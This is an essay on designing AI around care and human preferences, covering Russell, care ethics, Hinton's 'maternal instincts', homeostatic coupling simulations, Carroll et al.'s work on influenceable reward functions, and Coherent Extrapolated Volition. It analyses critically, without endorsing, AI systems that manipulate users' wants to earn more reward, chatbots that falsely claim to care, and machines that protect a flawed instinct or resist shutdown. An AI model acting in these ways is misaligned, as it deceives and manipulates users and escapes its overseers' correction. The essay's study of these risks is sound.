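Ruth may be right to refuse to drive Tom to the quack, but she is being paternalistic, because she is overriding his choice for his own good. A machine that could predict people's interests better than they can would have many more chances to do this. Russell replies in the interview that people do not want to become feeble and dependent, so a machine that understood their preferences would protect their autonomy. It would sometimes refuse to help, as parents eventually refuse to tie a child's shoelaces.

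Comparing adults to children is awkward. Refusing to help an adult respects their autonomy if they would rather manage alone, but a man with arthritis may just want his shoes tied. Russell is more cautious in *Human Compatible*, where he points out that "nudges", which arrange choices so that people choose better, assume that everyone wants a longer and healthier life. He would prefer tools that show people the long-term consequences of a decision and help them act on their own preferences.

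### One owner or everyone

A machine devoted to one person may be dangerous to everyone else. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* gives the example of an assistant that obtains the horn of an endangered rhino for its owner. Laws might not prevent this, because a clever assistant could find loopholes. Russell proposes that the machine take everyone's preferences into account.

Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us* describes where designing robots to be altruistic could lead. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie replies that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Harriet is rather proud of it, but wonders why she spent so much money on a robot that immediately left.

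As a compromise, Robbie could give Harriet's preferences extra weight but refuse to harm others for her sake. Most people follow a similar rule, and it is probably the best of the three designs. But preferences alone do not determine how much extra weight she should get. Harriet would choose a higher figure than people in Somalia would, and averaging everyone's answers would already give her the same weight as everyone else.

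### What is good for people

An altruist also has to know what benefits the person she is helping. Russell describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people held a hand in painfully cold water. One version lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The other added 30 seconds at 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which they would rather repeat, a large majority chose the longer version, which contained more pain but left a better memory because it ended less badly.

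A machine that wanted to benefit these people could either give them what they chose or spare them 30 seconds of pain. Asking them would not help, because they have already chosen. Russell doubts that the sum of momentary feelings is the right measure, since no law requires people to judge their lives that way. Kahneman called the choice a mistake, but he also thought that no theory of well-being could ignore what people want.

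Mistakes about what is good for someone can be moral mistakes too. Suppose Tom's doctors find that he is dying, and he has always said that he hates bad news. A machine that cared only about his comfort might lie to him, and he might lose the chance to make peace with his son. Russell would reply that a machine uncertain about Tom's preferences should find out what he wants before it acts. That would make it more careful, but even asking whether he would want to know could give the diagnosis away. The machine would also still be certain that only his preferences matter.

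## Care as a design principle

Tom needs the chance to make peace with his son, whether or not he has said he wants it. Some philosophers build ethics around needs like this one. They define care as sustained attention and response to the needs of particular people.

In *Caring* (1984), the American philosopher Nel Noddings writes that someone who cares gives the other person her full, receptive attention (engrossment), and her energy moves from her own projects to his (motivational displacement). A nurse who cared for Tom would try to learn how the illness looks to him, rather than imagine how she would feel in his place, and then help him with what matters to him. For Noddings, caring is complete only when the other person receives it as care, which Tom might show by relaxing, answering or getting on with his day. If the nurse's visits only make him feel bullied, they don't have a caring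 relation, however hard she tries.

The political theorist Joan Tronto treats care as work with four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person responds. An agency that delivers Tom's lunch every day but never finds out whether he eats it has left out the fourth. Tronto later added a fifth phase, about sharing this work justly. The philosopher Virginia Held holds that care is both a practice and a value by which to judge that practice, so kind intentions and busy carers do not guarantee good care. *Why care resists coding* (Wagner, 2026) draws on Tronto to give a minimal account of care in medicine, in which carers respond to needs as they arise over time, attend to each patient as a particular person, and can be held responsible for how they interpret and meet those needs.

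Altruism requires less than care in Noddings's sense. Someone who gives money anonymously to a hospital abroad may be more altruistic than Tom's nurse and do more good, but she isn't caring for anyone in that sense. She doesn't know the patients, giving may take her only a minute, and her gift helps them just as much if they never hear of her.

### A lonely man who asks for jokes

Walter is a 74-year-old widower. Every evening he asks an AI assistant for jokes and quiz questions, and he has told it that he wants nothing else. On Sundays he used to stop when his daughter called, but he has not done so for five weeks.

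A system that follows Walter's stated preferences tells him jokes. An altruistic system might work out that he would be happier with company and send him a list of local clubs. If it were equally altruistic towards everyone, it might then turn to somebody worse off. A caring system would tell him the jokes, since there is nothing wrong with them, and at some point ask after his daughter. If he said "busy" and wanted the next question, it would ask it and return to the subject another day. Whether this counts as care depends partly on how he takes it. The question has done some good if he says a little more about her or rings her, but it has failed if he feels spied on, even though he really was lonely.

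A preferentist could describe all of this as serving the preferences Walter would have if he thought about it, and in many cases the two approaches recommend the same thing. They differ if Walter has thought about it and still prefers jokes. The preferentist's system then has nothing more to find out about his loneliness, while a carer would accept his answer and keep noticing how he is. That continued attention could make a large difference to him over a year, even if it makes little difference on any one evening.

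### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped start the AI boom, brought care into the public debate in August 2025. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he said in Las Vegas that keeping machines submissive would not work once they were more intelligent than people. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, which works because evolution gave her instincts to respond to the baby. He wants researchers to give AI something similar. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," ABC 17 News quotes him as saying. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically, but he still recommended it that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI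 Takeover*.

Hinton also said that most AI mothers would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want us to die. This is a good reason to expect the instinct to last, since a mother who cares about her baby would refuse a pill that would stop her caring. But a system with a slightly wrong instinct would protect that instinct for the same reason, so engineers would need to get it right before the system became able to resist correction.

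A baby also has less control over its mother than the comparison suggests. It can get her to feed it at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. It will also grow up, whereas Hinton expects the gap between people and machines to widen. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that she disagreed with him and called instead for human-centred AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. An assistant with a mother's instincts might undermine Walter's agency, for example by ringing his daughter without telling him.

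Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, was more welcoming and called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. LeCun wants engineers to build systems that can pursue only the objectives people give them, within fixed guardrails. The two main guardrails would be subservience and empathy, with simpler rules beneath them. But mothers are not subservient to their children, and Hinton started from the view that subservience would fail. Both men think something like empathy should be built in, but they disagree about who would be in charge.

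### Machines with something to lose

Living things keep internal states, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the limits they need to survive. This is called homeostasis, and in animals like us, feelings help to guide it. The neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) proposed giving robots a similar process in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*. A robot made of soft materials that register damage would have a condition of its own to maintain, so events could go well or badly for it. They suggest that such a machine might come to care about what it does.

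Such a machine would care only for itself. A crocodile regulates its body well but cares little about its neighbours. Christov-Moore, Reggente, Damasio and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to empathy. They argued that work on artificial empathy had focused on recognising emotions and responding suitably but had left out feeling, and that this encourages sociopathic behaviour. The swindler who reads the widow so well has the abilities they think are not enough. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio proposes a machine that plans "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

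In the version Crable describes, harm to someone else would matter to the machine through internal variables that represent the system's health. Undesirable actions disturb these variables, and good actions stabilize them. But if designers decide which actions are undesirable, this is a reward function described in terms of health, and it is just as hard to write. A more interesting design would let someone else's distress disturb the machine's own state directly, without a list of approved actions.

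### Agents that feel each other's hunger

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) simulated such a design, taking the idea from experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food, and its partner has none. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At every step, high energy has a 10% chance of turning low, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. The possessor can eat the food, which sets its energy to high, or pass it, which sets the partner's energy to high. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the round ends.

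The possessor earns reward by reducing its "drive", D, which measures how far it is from the state it should be in. D is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, when energy is high, and −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, when energy is low. In the coupled conditions, half of the partner's drive counts too:

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Suppose the possessor is high and the partner is low. If the possessor eats, it stays high and nothing changes, so the reward is 0. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of dropping to low, which costs 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29, on average. Without coupling, passing is therefore a loss. With coupling, passing also removes half of the partner's 2.94, a gain of 1.47, so the expected reward is about 1.18 and the possessor does better by sharing. When both are low, eating gains 2.94 and passing gains only 1.47, so even a coupled possessor should feed itself first. (This looks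 only one step ahead, whereas the agents learned to maximise reward over many steps.)

Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each.

| Condition | Can the possessor see the partner's energy? | Does the partner's energy affect its reward? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | It rarely shares, and rounds stay short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective | No | Yes | It shares often, whether or not the partner is hungry |
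| Full | Yes | Yes | It shares more selectively, when the partner is low |

The middle rows each resemble one of Noddings's two elements without the other. An agent with only attention watches its partner starve, while one with only displacement keeps handing food to a partner who may have just eaten.

The pattern held when the possessor had to fetch the food and carry it along a row of squares. It also held in an open field where an accident could leave either agent unable to move until the other fed it. In another test, the possessor could not see the partner's energy directly, only five numbers that served as an emotional expression. It learned what its own expressions meant and used that to read the partner's. In the row of squares, both agents survived for an average of about 350 steps when the possessor could only read expressions, about 2,150 when it was coupled to what it read, and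 between 2,600 and 2,800 when it had both the reading and the coupling.

The contrast between seeing and coupling is less of a discovery than it looks, because Yoshida and Man's own analysis shows that eating is always the best choice for a possessor that has only its own energy to maintain. Information about the partner could not have changed what it should do. Their formula for drive also has the same form as Russell's formula for Alice, with her concern for Bob set at 0.5. The simulation confirms that agents can learn to share well once someone has made the partner's need count, but it doesn't show where that concern could come from. Reading expressions also worked because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. A robot would learn little about Walter's silence from the state of its own battery.

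Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, replies to part of this objection with a smaller program in which every step can be inspected. The planner evaluates only the agent's own predicted condition, with no separate term for the partner's welfare, but the partner's distress disturbs that condition in proportion to a coupling strength λ. In the simplest game, the agent with the food starts with energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The agent switches from eating to sharing when λ reaches about 0.91. At 0.95, sharing leaves them with 0.54 and 0.44, compared with 0.79 and 0.19 if the agent had eaten. When Sanyal cut the coupling, or gave the agent a false reading of its partner's energy, the helping stopped, though the planner had not changed.

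In a longer task, coupling led the agents to help only when they used energy slowly. When they used it faster, no coupling strength that Sanyal tried was enough to rescue the partner. Sanyal also says that none of this amounts to empathy or altruism.

That caution is justified, because an agent that helps in order to settle its own condition might find a way to settle it without helping. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had people watch a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Those who mainly felt upset tended not to help if they were free to stop watching, while those who felt for her mostly helped anyway. The agents in these simulations could not block their partner's signal, and a useful test would be to give them that option and see whether they use it. A coupled assistant could similarly avoid helping Walter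 by keeping him laughing every night without ever making him less lonely.

### Care out of self-interest

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, think care might develop without any built-in coupling. They start with an agent that can be damaged and die. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it needs to keep many options open, which they call empowerment. Other agents affect which options it has, so over a long enough period it often benefits from keeping them capable too. They add that such an agent has no fixed boundary between itself and its surroundings, so it may come to treat others as part of itself when they are reliable and well coordinated with it.

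They outline a way to test this in simulations, and Yoshida and Man's open field already provides a small test. Each agent there might later need rescuing, yet the uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other. This was hardly a fair test, because each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps and discounted the future so steeply that a reward 100 steps away counted for about a third as much as an immediate one.

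A deeper problem is that the argument gives the agent a reason to look after only useful partners. Tom is dying and will never be useful to it again. Someone with dementia is neither reliable nor well coordinated, so they would be among the last people the agent came to treat as part of itself. Care ethics began with people like these, who cannot return the help they receive or keep up with others. A machine with a drive to survive would also have a reason to resist being switched off, which Russell's design deliberately leaves out.

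All these simulated agents are far simpler than a language model. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) proposes a more relevant test, in which one model's internal state would affect another's and researchers would look for helping or sharing. Roshni Lulla, a doctoral student in psychology at the University of Southern California, has tried a less ambitious test on released chatbots. Crable reports that Lulla found it disturbingly easy to prompt them into psychopathic behaviour, but strongly prosocial prompts left them "just kind of neutral". A prompt gives a model instructions but nothing to lose, so this result is not evidence for or against artificial vulnerability.

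### Care and intelligence

A more ambitious theory makes care the source of intelligence. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) define stress as the gap between how things are and how they would best be for an agent, care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the ability to find ways to relieve it. They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium deals with nearby sugar, and a dog probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, but a person can work for a future after her own death.

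Doctor and colleagues model concern for others on the gap junction, a channel that directly joins neighbouring cells. When an injury sends calcium through this channel, nothing marks which cell the calcium came from, so the receiving cell responds as if it had been injured itself. They suggest that an AI system could extend its concern in a similar way, by using the sensors that monitor its own stress to monitor the stress of others. As a design principle, they propose the Bodhisattva vow, a Buddhist commitment to seek awakening for the sake of all living beings. They argue that because the vow covers all beings everywhere, it does not limit the system's goals, and therefore does not limit how far its intelligence can grow.

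A larger goal gives a system more to learn, but adopting the goal does not make it more capable. A child who vows to cure every disease does not know any more biology as a result. A wide concern also need not be kind. Doctor and colleagues consider Māra, a demon in Buddhist scripture who wants to prevent everyone's awakening. They answer that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which takes less knowledge than helping. This seems to underestimate Māra's task, since a demon who had to keep frustrating billions of inventive people would need to know them very well. The Bodhisattva's concern is also for all beings equally, so it is closer to altruism than to what Noddings means by care.

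### Does moral understanding grow out of care?

The case for designing care into machines can also be put as an argument about moral understanding:

1. In humans, moral understanding grows out of being cared for and caring for others.
2. Machines lack this background unless someone builds it in.
3. So designers should build in care first.

Noddings gives one version of the first premise. She thinks people begin with natural caring, as when a mother gets up for her baby because she wants to. When she does not want to, she can draw on her memories of caring and being cared for, an effort Noddings calls ethical caring. Some evidence from psychology supports the premise. Grazyna Kochanska found that when mothers and toddlers responded warmly and readily to each other, the children were later more likely to keep rules with nobody watching. This does not prove that the relationship was the cause,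 since an easy-going child might both get on with her mother and keep rules. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also had to assume an early attachment before the learner in their model could acquire concern for anyone else.

It is plausible that moral understanding usually starts with care, but care can also distort it. A father who loves his son may get him a job that another applicant deserved. A mother may be so sure of what her grown daughter needs that she never lets her leave home. Tronto warned about both dangers. By the standards of care ethics, the mother is caring badly, because she has stopped paying attention to how her daughter responds. The father is harder for care ethics to fault, because his son is delighted. The objection is that he was unfair to the other applicant, whom he has never met. Held accepts that justice must have a place alongside care. A machine would need justice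 even more than a parent does, because the same system may be advising both applicants.

### What machines lack

The second premise is obviously true in the sense that no machine has had a childhood. But language models learn from the writing of people who did, and in Anthropic's experiments, further training on documents and stories made a model behave much better without giving it anything like a body. The vulnerable designs don't supply a childhood either. Yoshida and Man set the coupling at 0.5, and nobody looked after the possessor. Their agents therefore lack a history of being cared for, which matters if moral understanding depends on one. If it depends only on ending up with concern for others, coupling and training on text are both candidates for producing that concern.

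Language models can already produce the behaviour of a carer, which creates a different problem. *The compassion illusion* describes companion and therapy chatbots that offer comforting, empathetic dialogue, and users who call them "safe" or "understanding". Such programs can reduce loneliness. But if Walter's assistant tells him that it has been thinking about him all day, it is telling him something false, and he might turn down a neighbour's invitation because he believes someone is waiting for him at home. (Whether users do become dependent in this way is a question for evidence.)

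Wagner is more concerned about who is responsible. Suppose a hospital sends a patient home and has a chatbot check on her. It asks about pain, fever and medication, reassures her, and reports any warning signs. It may catch an infection, but no professional will notice what she leaves out, and it is unclear who is responsible if the reassurance is wrong. Over time, hospitals may start to treat completed check-ins as good care. Wagner cites an experiment in which patients considered scenarios with care from a doctor, from AI overseen by a doctor, or from AI alone. Those given the AI-only scenario reported lower trust and satisfaction. This shows what patients expect, not how well such care would work.

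These objections are strong against pretending and against leaving nobody in charge, but weaker against a system that pays attention and is honest about what it is. The remark "You haven't mentioned your daughter lately" can be true and useful to Walter even if the system feels nothing. Wagner also allows that AI may be defensible where it helps human carers who remain accountable.

### Whether care has to come first

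Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Children learn to care before they can follow an argument about justice, but engineers need not build abilities in the order children acquire them.

Building in vulnerability first could also be cruel. If the machine feels its vulnerable state, it will suffer whenever the people it serves do, and an assistant used by a million lonely people would suffer a great deal. Its makers would then have duties to it. *Artificial consciousness* reports a proposal to halt research on artificial consciousness until 2050 for fear of creating machines that suffer. It also mentions the more hopeful idea that a conscious system could limit its suffering through something like Buddhist meditative states. But a machine that was never troubled by other people's pain would lack what Damasio wants to give it.

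If the machine doesn't feel its vulnerable state, we needn't worry that it suffers, but Christov-Moore and colleagues' complaint about empathy without feeling then applies to their own remedy. Whether moral understanding requires feeling is disputed, but helping does not seem to require it. Yoshida and Man's possessor shared its food, though its internal state could only be "high" or "low" and it presumably felt nothing.

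Designers could therefore start with the parts of care that require neither suffering nor a will to survive. Walter's assistant could track how he has been over the weeks, with his permission, notice when a question annoys him, and offer to help him contact his daughter. It would also need safeguards against a carer's faults, such as deciding it knows better than Walter whether he should ring her.

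## Learning the wants of people who change

After a year of jokes every evening, Walter may no longer mind that his daughter has stopped calling. An assistant that works out what he wants today would then see no problem. But a year ago he would have been dismayed to learn he would end up like this, and he might be dismayed again if he saw clearly what he had lost. The assistant can't serve all of Walter's wants at once, so it has to give priority to the wants he has now, used to have, will come to have, or would have if he knew more.

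People sometimes ask for help against their own future wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either break her first instruction or override what she wants now. In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

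### How wants change

Suppose Alice stops eating meat. She may have lost her taste for it, in which case she needs no reason and could go back to eating meat without having made a mistake. Or she may have read a report on how farms treat pigs and concluded that she shouldn't pay for that treatment. She would then have a reason for the change, and grounds to reconsider if the report turned out to be false. Or her assistant, which earns a reward whenever she orders from a vegetarian restaurant, may have shown her pictures of rotten meat until the thought of a steak made her feel sick.

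The third kind of change can overlap with the others. If the assistant had shown her an accurate report on pig farms, it would have caused the change by giving her a reason, as a good teacher does. So we can't condemn a change just because a system caused it. It matters more whether the change depended on her own judgement and whether what she learned was true.

A system that records only what Alice orders will show in every case that she has stopped ordering steak. It may also infer changes that haven't happened. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods of learning rewards have trouble distinguishing a change in what a person fundamentally wants from a change in beliefs or a passing state, such as not wanting another breakfast right after eating one.

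A system also cannot avoid all influence on what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences by acting on them and talking about them. After choosing between two options, people often come to value the chosen one more, especially if they had no strong view before. They also like a medical treatment better when a doctor gives its survival rate than when the doctor gives the equivalent death rate. An assistant that asks Alice what she wants may therefore help shape her preference.

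### Two plans

Suppose an assistant can arrange Helen's next ten months in one of two ways. Plan A keeps her evenings free for films and friends. Each month is worth 1 unit by her present wants, which don't change under this plan. Plan B signs her up to sit with patients at a hospice. The first three months are hard and worth 0.5 each. By the fourth month she has come to care about the work, and each of the remaining seven months is worth 2 by her new wants but nothing by her old ones.

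| Way of counting | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Every month by her old wants | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 0 = 1.5 |
| Each month by the wants she has at the time | 10 × 1 = 10 | 3 × 0.5 + 7 × 2 = 15.5 |

Plan A does better on the first row of the table and Plan B on the second. Even if the assistant could predict Helen's wants perfectly in every month of either plan, those predictions would only supply the numbers in the table, not determine which row to use. Asking her would not settle it either, because she might well favour the first row today and the second after seven months at the hospice.

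Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Plan B instead introduces Helen to a sect. She has three uneasy months and then seven devoted ones. Most people would be glad for the hospice volunteer and alarmed for the sect member. Since the totals are identical, no rule based only on them can give the right answer in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues make this argument with two examples of their own. In one, a system shows Bob conspiracy theories until he wants more of them. In the other, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer nudges her to exercise until she is glad of the nudges. The two cases have the same mathematical structure. Carroll and colleagues concede that the argument relies partly on what the model leaves out. A fuller description of Helen's case would include the fact that the sect lies to its recruits and cuts them off from their friends. But somebody has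 to decide that lies and isolation discredit a change of heart, and that is a moral judgement about how people may influence each other. More data about what Helen wants, before or after she changes, would not supply that judgement.

The second row also assumes that a unit represents the same amount of satisfaction before and after the change. Helen's choices in the eighth month show that she prefers the hospice to the cinema, but not how her satisfaction compares with what it was before the change. If each unit by her new wants counts for only half as much, Plan B is worth 1.5 + 7 = 8.5, and Plan A becomes the better plan.

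### Eight candidate objectives

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step, each action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. In Carroll and colleagues' version, an action can also change the person's reward function, so designers must choose which reward function scores each step. The paper compares eight ways to choose. The last column below applies each one to Helen, assuming that Plan A is what would happen if the assistant did nothing.

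| Objective | Wants that count | Main weakness | Plan for Helen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each step | Rewards changing her wants to ones that score higher | B |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Ignores every earlier objection | B, unless she comes to hate the first three months |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Can hold her to wants she would outgrow | A |
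| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that path | A |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do | A |
| Myopic reward | Her present wants, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation, and makes the system less capable | A |
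| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it | Either |
| ParetoUD | All the wants she could come to have, none of which may rate the plan below doing nothing | Often permits only doing nothing | A |

Except for the privileged objective, every objective that would send Helen to the hospice would also send her to the sect. A designer who used the privileged objective could get both cases right, but only by deciding in advance which wants were better.

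Bob's case shows how real-time reward encourages influence. By his original wants, leaving him alone scores 10 a step and showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, each new one scores 100. Over two steps, leaving him alone wins by 20 to 0. Over three, influencing him wins by 100 to 30, so a system that plans three steps ahead has a reason to change him. (On the same count, Plan B overtakes Plan A in Helen's fifth month.)

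A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will offer clickbait, because the clicks come immediately and the user loses trust only later.

Carroll and colleagues show that serving a person's initial wants can also be unsafe, even though the system seems to gain nothing by changing wants that it will go on ignoring. In one of their examples, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Once he becomes one he hates it, and each step scores −10 by his new wants. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the system first learns his wants, it will pull him back to those beliefs whenever he starts to doubt them.

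ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, requires the system's plan to be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of wants the person could come to have. ("UD" is short for unambiguous desirability.) If several plans pass, the system picks one that no other passing plan beats on every count. This rule would have kept the sect away from Helen. But wants that nobody should respect can also block a plan, so a man who could become a cruel husband might get no help in becoming a kind one. In the examples of Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

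The examples are simple, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. The analysis also assumes that the system already knows everyone's reward functions and how they will change, which makes the negative result stronger because the objectives fail even with that knowledge. A more important gap, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that their model cannot directly represent wants about how one's wants should change. Alice's first request expressed such a want, and a system that recorded it would have a good reason to refuse when she asked for fast food. Recording such wants would help Helen less, because a devoted member of the sect would approve of how the sect recruited her.

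Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self to serve. That is true, but people who help well rely on a sense of which changes are good for a friend, and none of the formal objectives includes that sense unless designers add it.

### Making people easier to satisfy

Russell, one of Carroll's co-authors, had given a similar warning in *Human Compatible*, using the example of the recommender algorithm that chooses what people see online. In a passage quoted by Ashton and Franklin (2022), he writes that it "learns how to modify the state of its environment", meaning the user's mind, to get more reward. This can happen without anyone intending it. Such systems usually get their reward from clicks as they happen, and users whose wants are easy to satisfy click more.

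This creates a problem for Russell's design. His robot Robbie is unsure what Harriet wants, so it asks her before booking an expensive hotel because she might refuse. But if Robbie has spent months making her fond of expensive hotels, she will agree and mean it. Robbie's uncertainty helps protect Harriet from mistakes about what she wants, but not from Robbie changing what she wants.

Russell could reply that his definition of preferences covers everything a person might care about, however far into the future. Harriet's present wish not to be manipulated in this way would then count against Robbie's scheme. That seems right for hotels, but it is less attractive for a slave owner in 1750 who would hate to become the sort of person who frees his slaves. A machine that put his present wishes ahead of his later ones would keep him from changing for the better.

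### Idealised wants

Designers might instead aim at what a person would want after some improvement. In his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. His example is a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

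An adviser of this kind handles the sect case better than a sum of Helen's satisfactions does, because the adviser would know that the sect's leaders are lying. The hospice case is harder. To be fully informed, Helen's adviser must know what it is like to sit with the dying, and perhaps nobody can know that without doing it for months. If doing it would change what she cares about, an adviser who had done it might recommend Plan B, while one who had only read about it might recommend Plan A. Requiring the adviser to be fully informed does not settle which of the two we should consult.

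The adviser also considers only the person's own good, and so might not object to the man who enjoys humiliating his colleague. Railton treats moral rightness separately, as what would be rational from a standpoint that counts everyone's interests equally.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an extremely powerful AI should work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they want to be, and had developed further together, and then act where those wishes agree.

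Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. In a harder case, Fred decides to murder Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of what Fred wants in the relevant sense.

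Predictions of this kind become less reliable the further they go, so Yudkowsky adds precautions. The AI should track how unpredictable and self-contradictory the extrapolated wishes are, and how hard it would be to explain them to people as they are now. It should heed a warning from people's distant future selves much more readily than an instruction. For example, if those selves probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. If the predictions become too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer.

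This proposal is attractive because it makes moral growth part of the target. Yudkowsky wants the AI to look for practices that seem normal now but people would come to see as crimes, as they did with slavery. He suggests that keeping chimpanzees in cages might be one. A system that had learned only the preferences people held in 1750 would have no reason to look for such practices.

But Fred's case turns out well because Fred already condemns hatred. Huckleberry Finn also wishes he were a better person, but everyone around him has taught him that helping Jim escape slavery is theft. If we made Huck more like the person he wishes he were, he might turn Jim in. Yudkowsky could answer that the improved Huck would also know more and would have talked with more people, including Jim. That would probably save Jim, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give Huck's picture of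 a good person against his affection for his friend. The obvious reason to favour the affection is that we already think it is the better guide.

Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers must choose a starting procedure, and hopes it need only be good enough for people's extrapolated selves to write a better one. This would work if many reasonable starting points led to the same result, but a procedure that began by strengthening Huck's conscience might produce a Huck who was content with that procedure. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he describes the aim as combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species. These are roughly the states in which people's principles and judgements fit together, and a consistent slave-catcher could reach one too.

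There may also be no single place for everyone to reach. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to settle a puzzle about a mathematical game. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* doubts that anyone can tell whether the extrapolation converges, or whether it has a unique result, and proposes using the evolutionary science of moral intuitions to define human values and explain when people get them wrong. But evolution can explain loyalty to one's own tribe as easily as a sense of fairness, so it cannot tell us that growing out of the first is progress. (Yudkowsky himself added a note calling his essay obsolete before he had finished it, because he had confused the starting procedure with a description of a good world to live in.)

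Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how people's values change instead of predicting where they will end up. They want those values to develop in ways that are coherent, well grounded in evidence, free from manipulation and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. This comes closer to capturing the difference between the hospice and the sect, because it takes into account how Helen came to change. But someone who became steadily more callous through honest argument and careful thought would still meet these conditions, unless callousness itself counted as a failure of growth.

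### When a system learns from people who learn from it

A system that talks to millions of people and then trains on what they write could change the views of a whole population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop entrenches people's existing beliefs and could eventually lead to "lock-in", where people are stuck with false beliefs.

They begin with a mathematical model in which 100 people and one AI system try to estimate some quantity, and each person keeps taking her own noisy measurements. At every step, the system combines everyone's current estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁, and announces the result. Each person adds the announcement to her own evidence with a weight of λ₂. She mistakenly treats it as independent evidence, although it already includes her own earlier estimate, so she counts the same evidence twice and passes her inflated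 confidence back to the system.

Each trip round the loop multiplies the weight of old evidence by 100 × λ₁ × λ₂. If both weights are 0.09, the multiplier is 0.81. The echo then shrinks to 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53 of its original strength, and fresh measurements eventually correct any early errors. If both weights are 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, so the echo grows and fresh measurements never catch up. In general, with N participants including the system, the group locks in when

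(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Fairly modest trust is therefore enough in a large group, though Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each contribution less as the group grows. They also mention that the model leaves out forces such as fact-checking and abilities that AI systems acquire independently of people.

The result is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here means anything other than exactly right. A group with good early measurements could lock in a value very close to the truth. In the model, there is also a correct value to find, so it applies directly to moral views only if moral questions have correct answers. People who doubt that they do could still worry about a population that grows more confident without learning anything new.

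Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 agents run by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, another copy of the model read and summarized all their opinions, and the agents revised their views after consulting it as a trusted authority. Opinions, measured from 0 to 1, converged near one end of the scale in every simulation. One topic was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the late Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not retiring, and the average opinion on it moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

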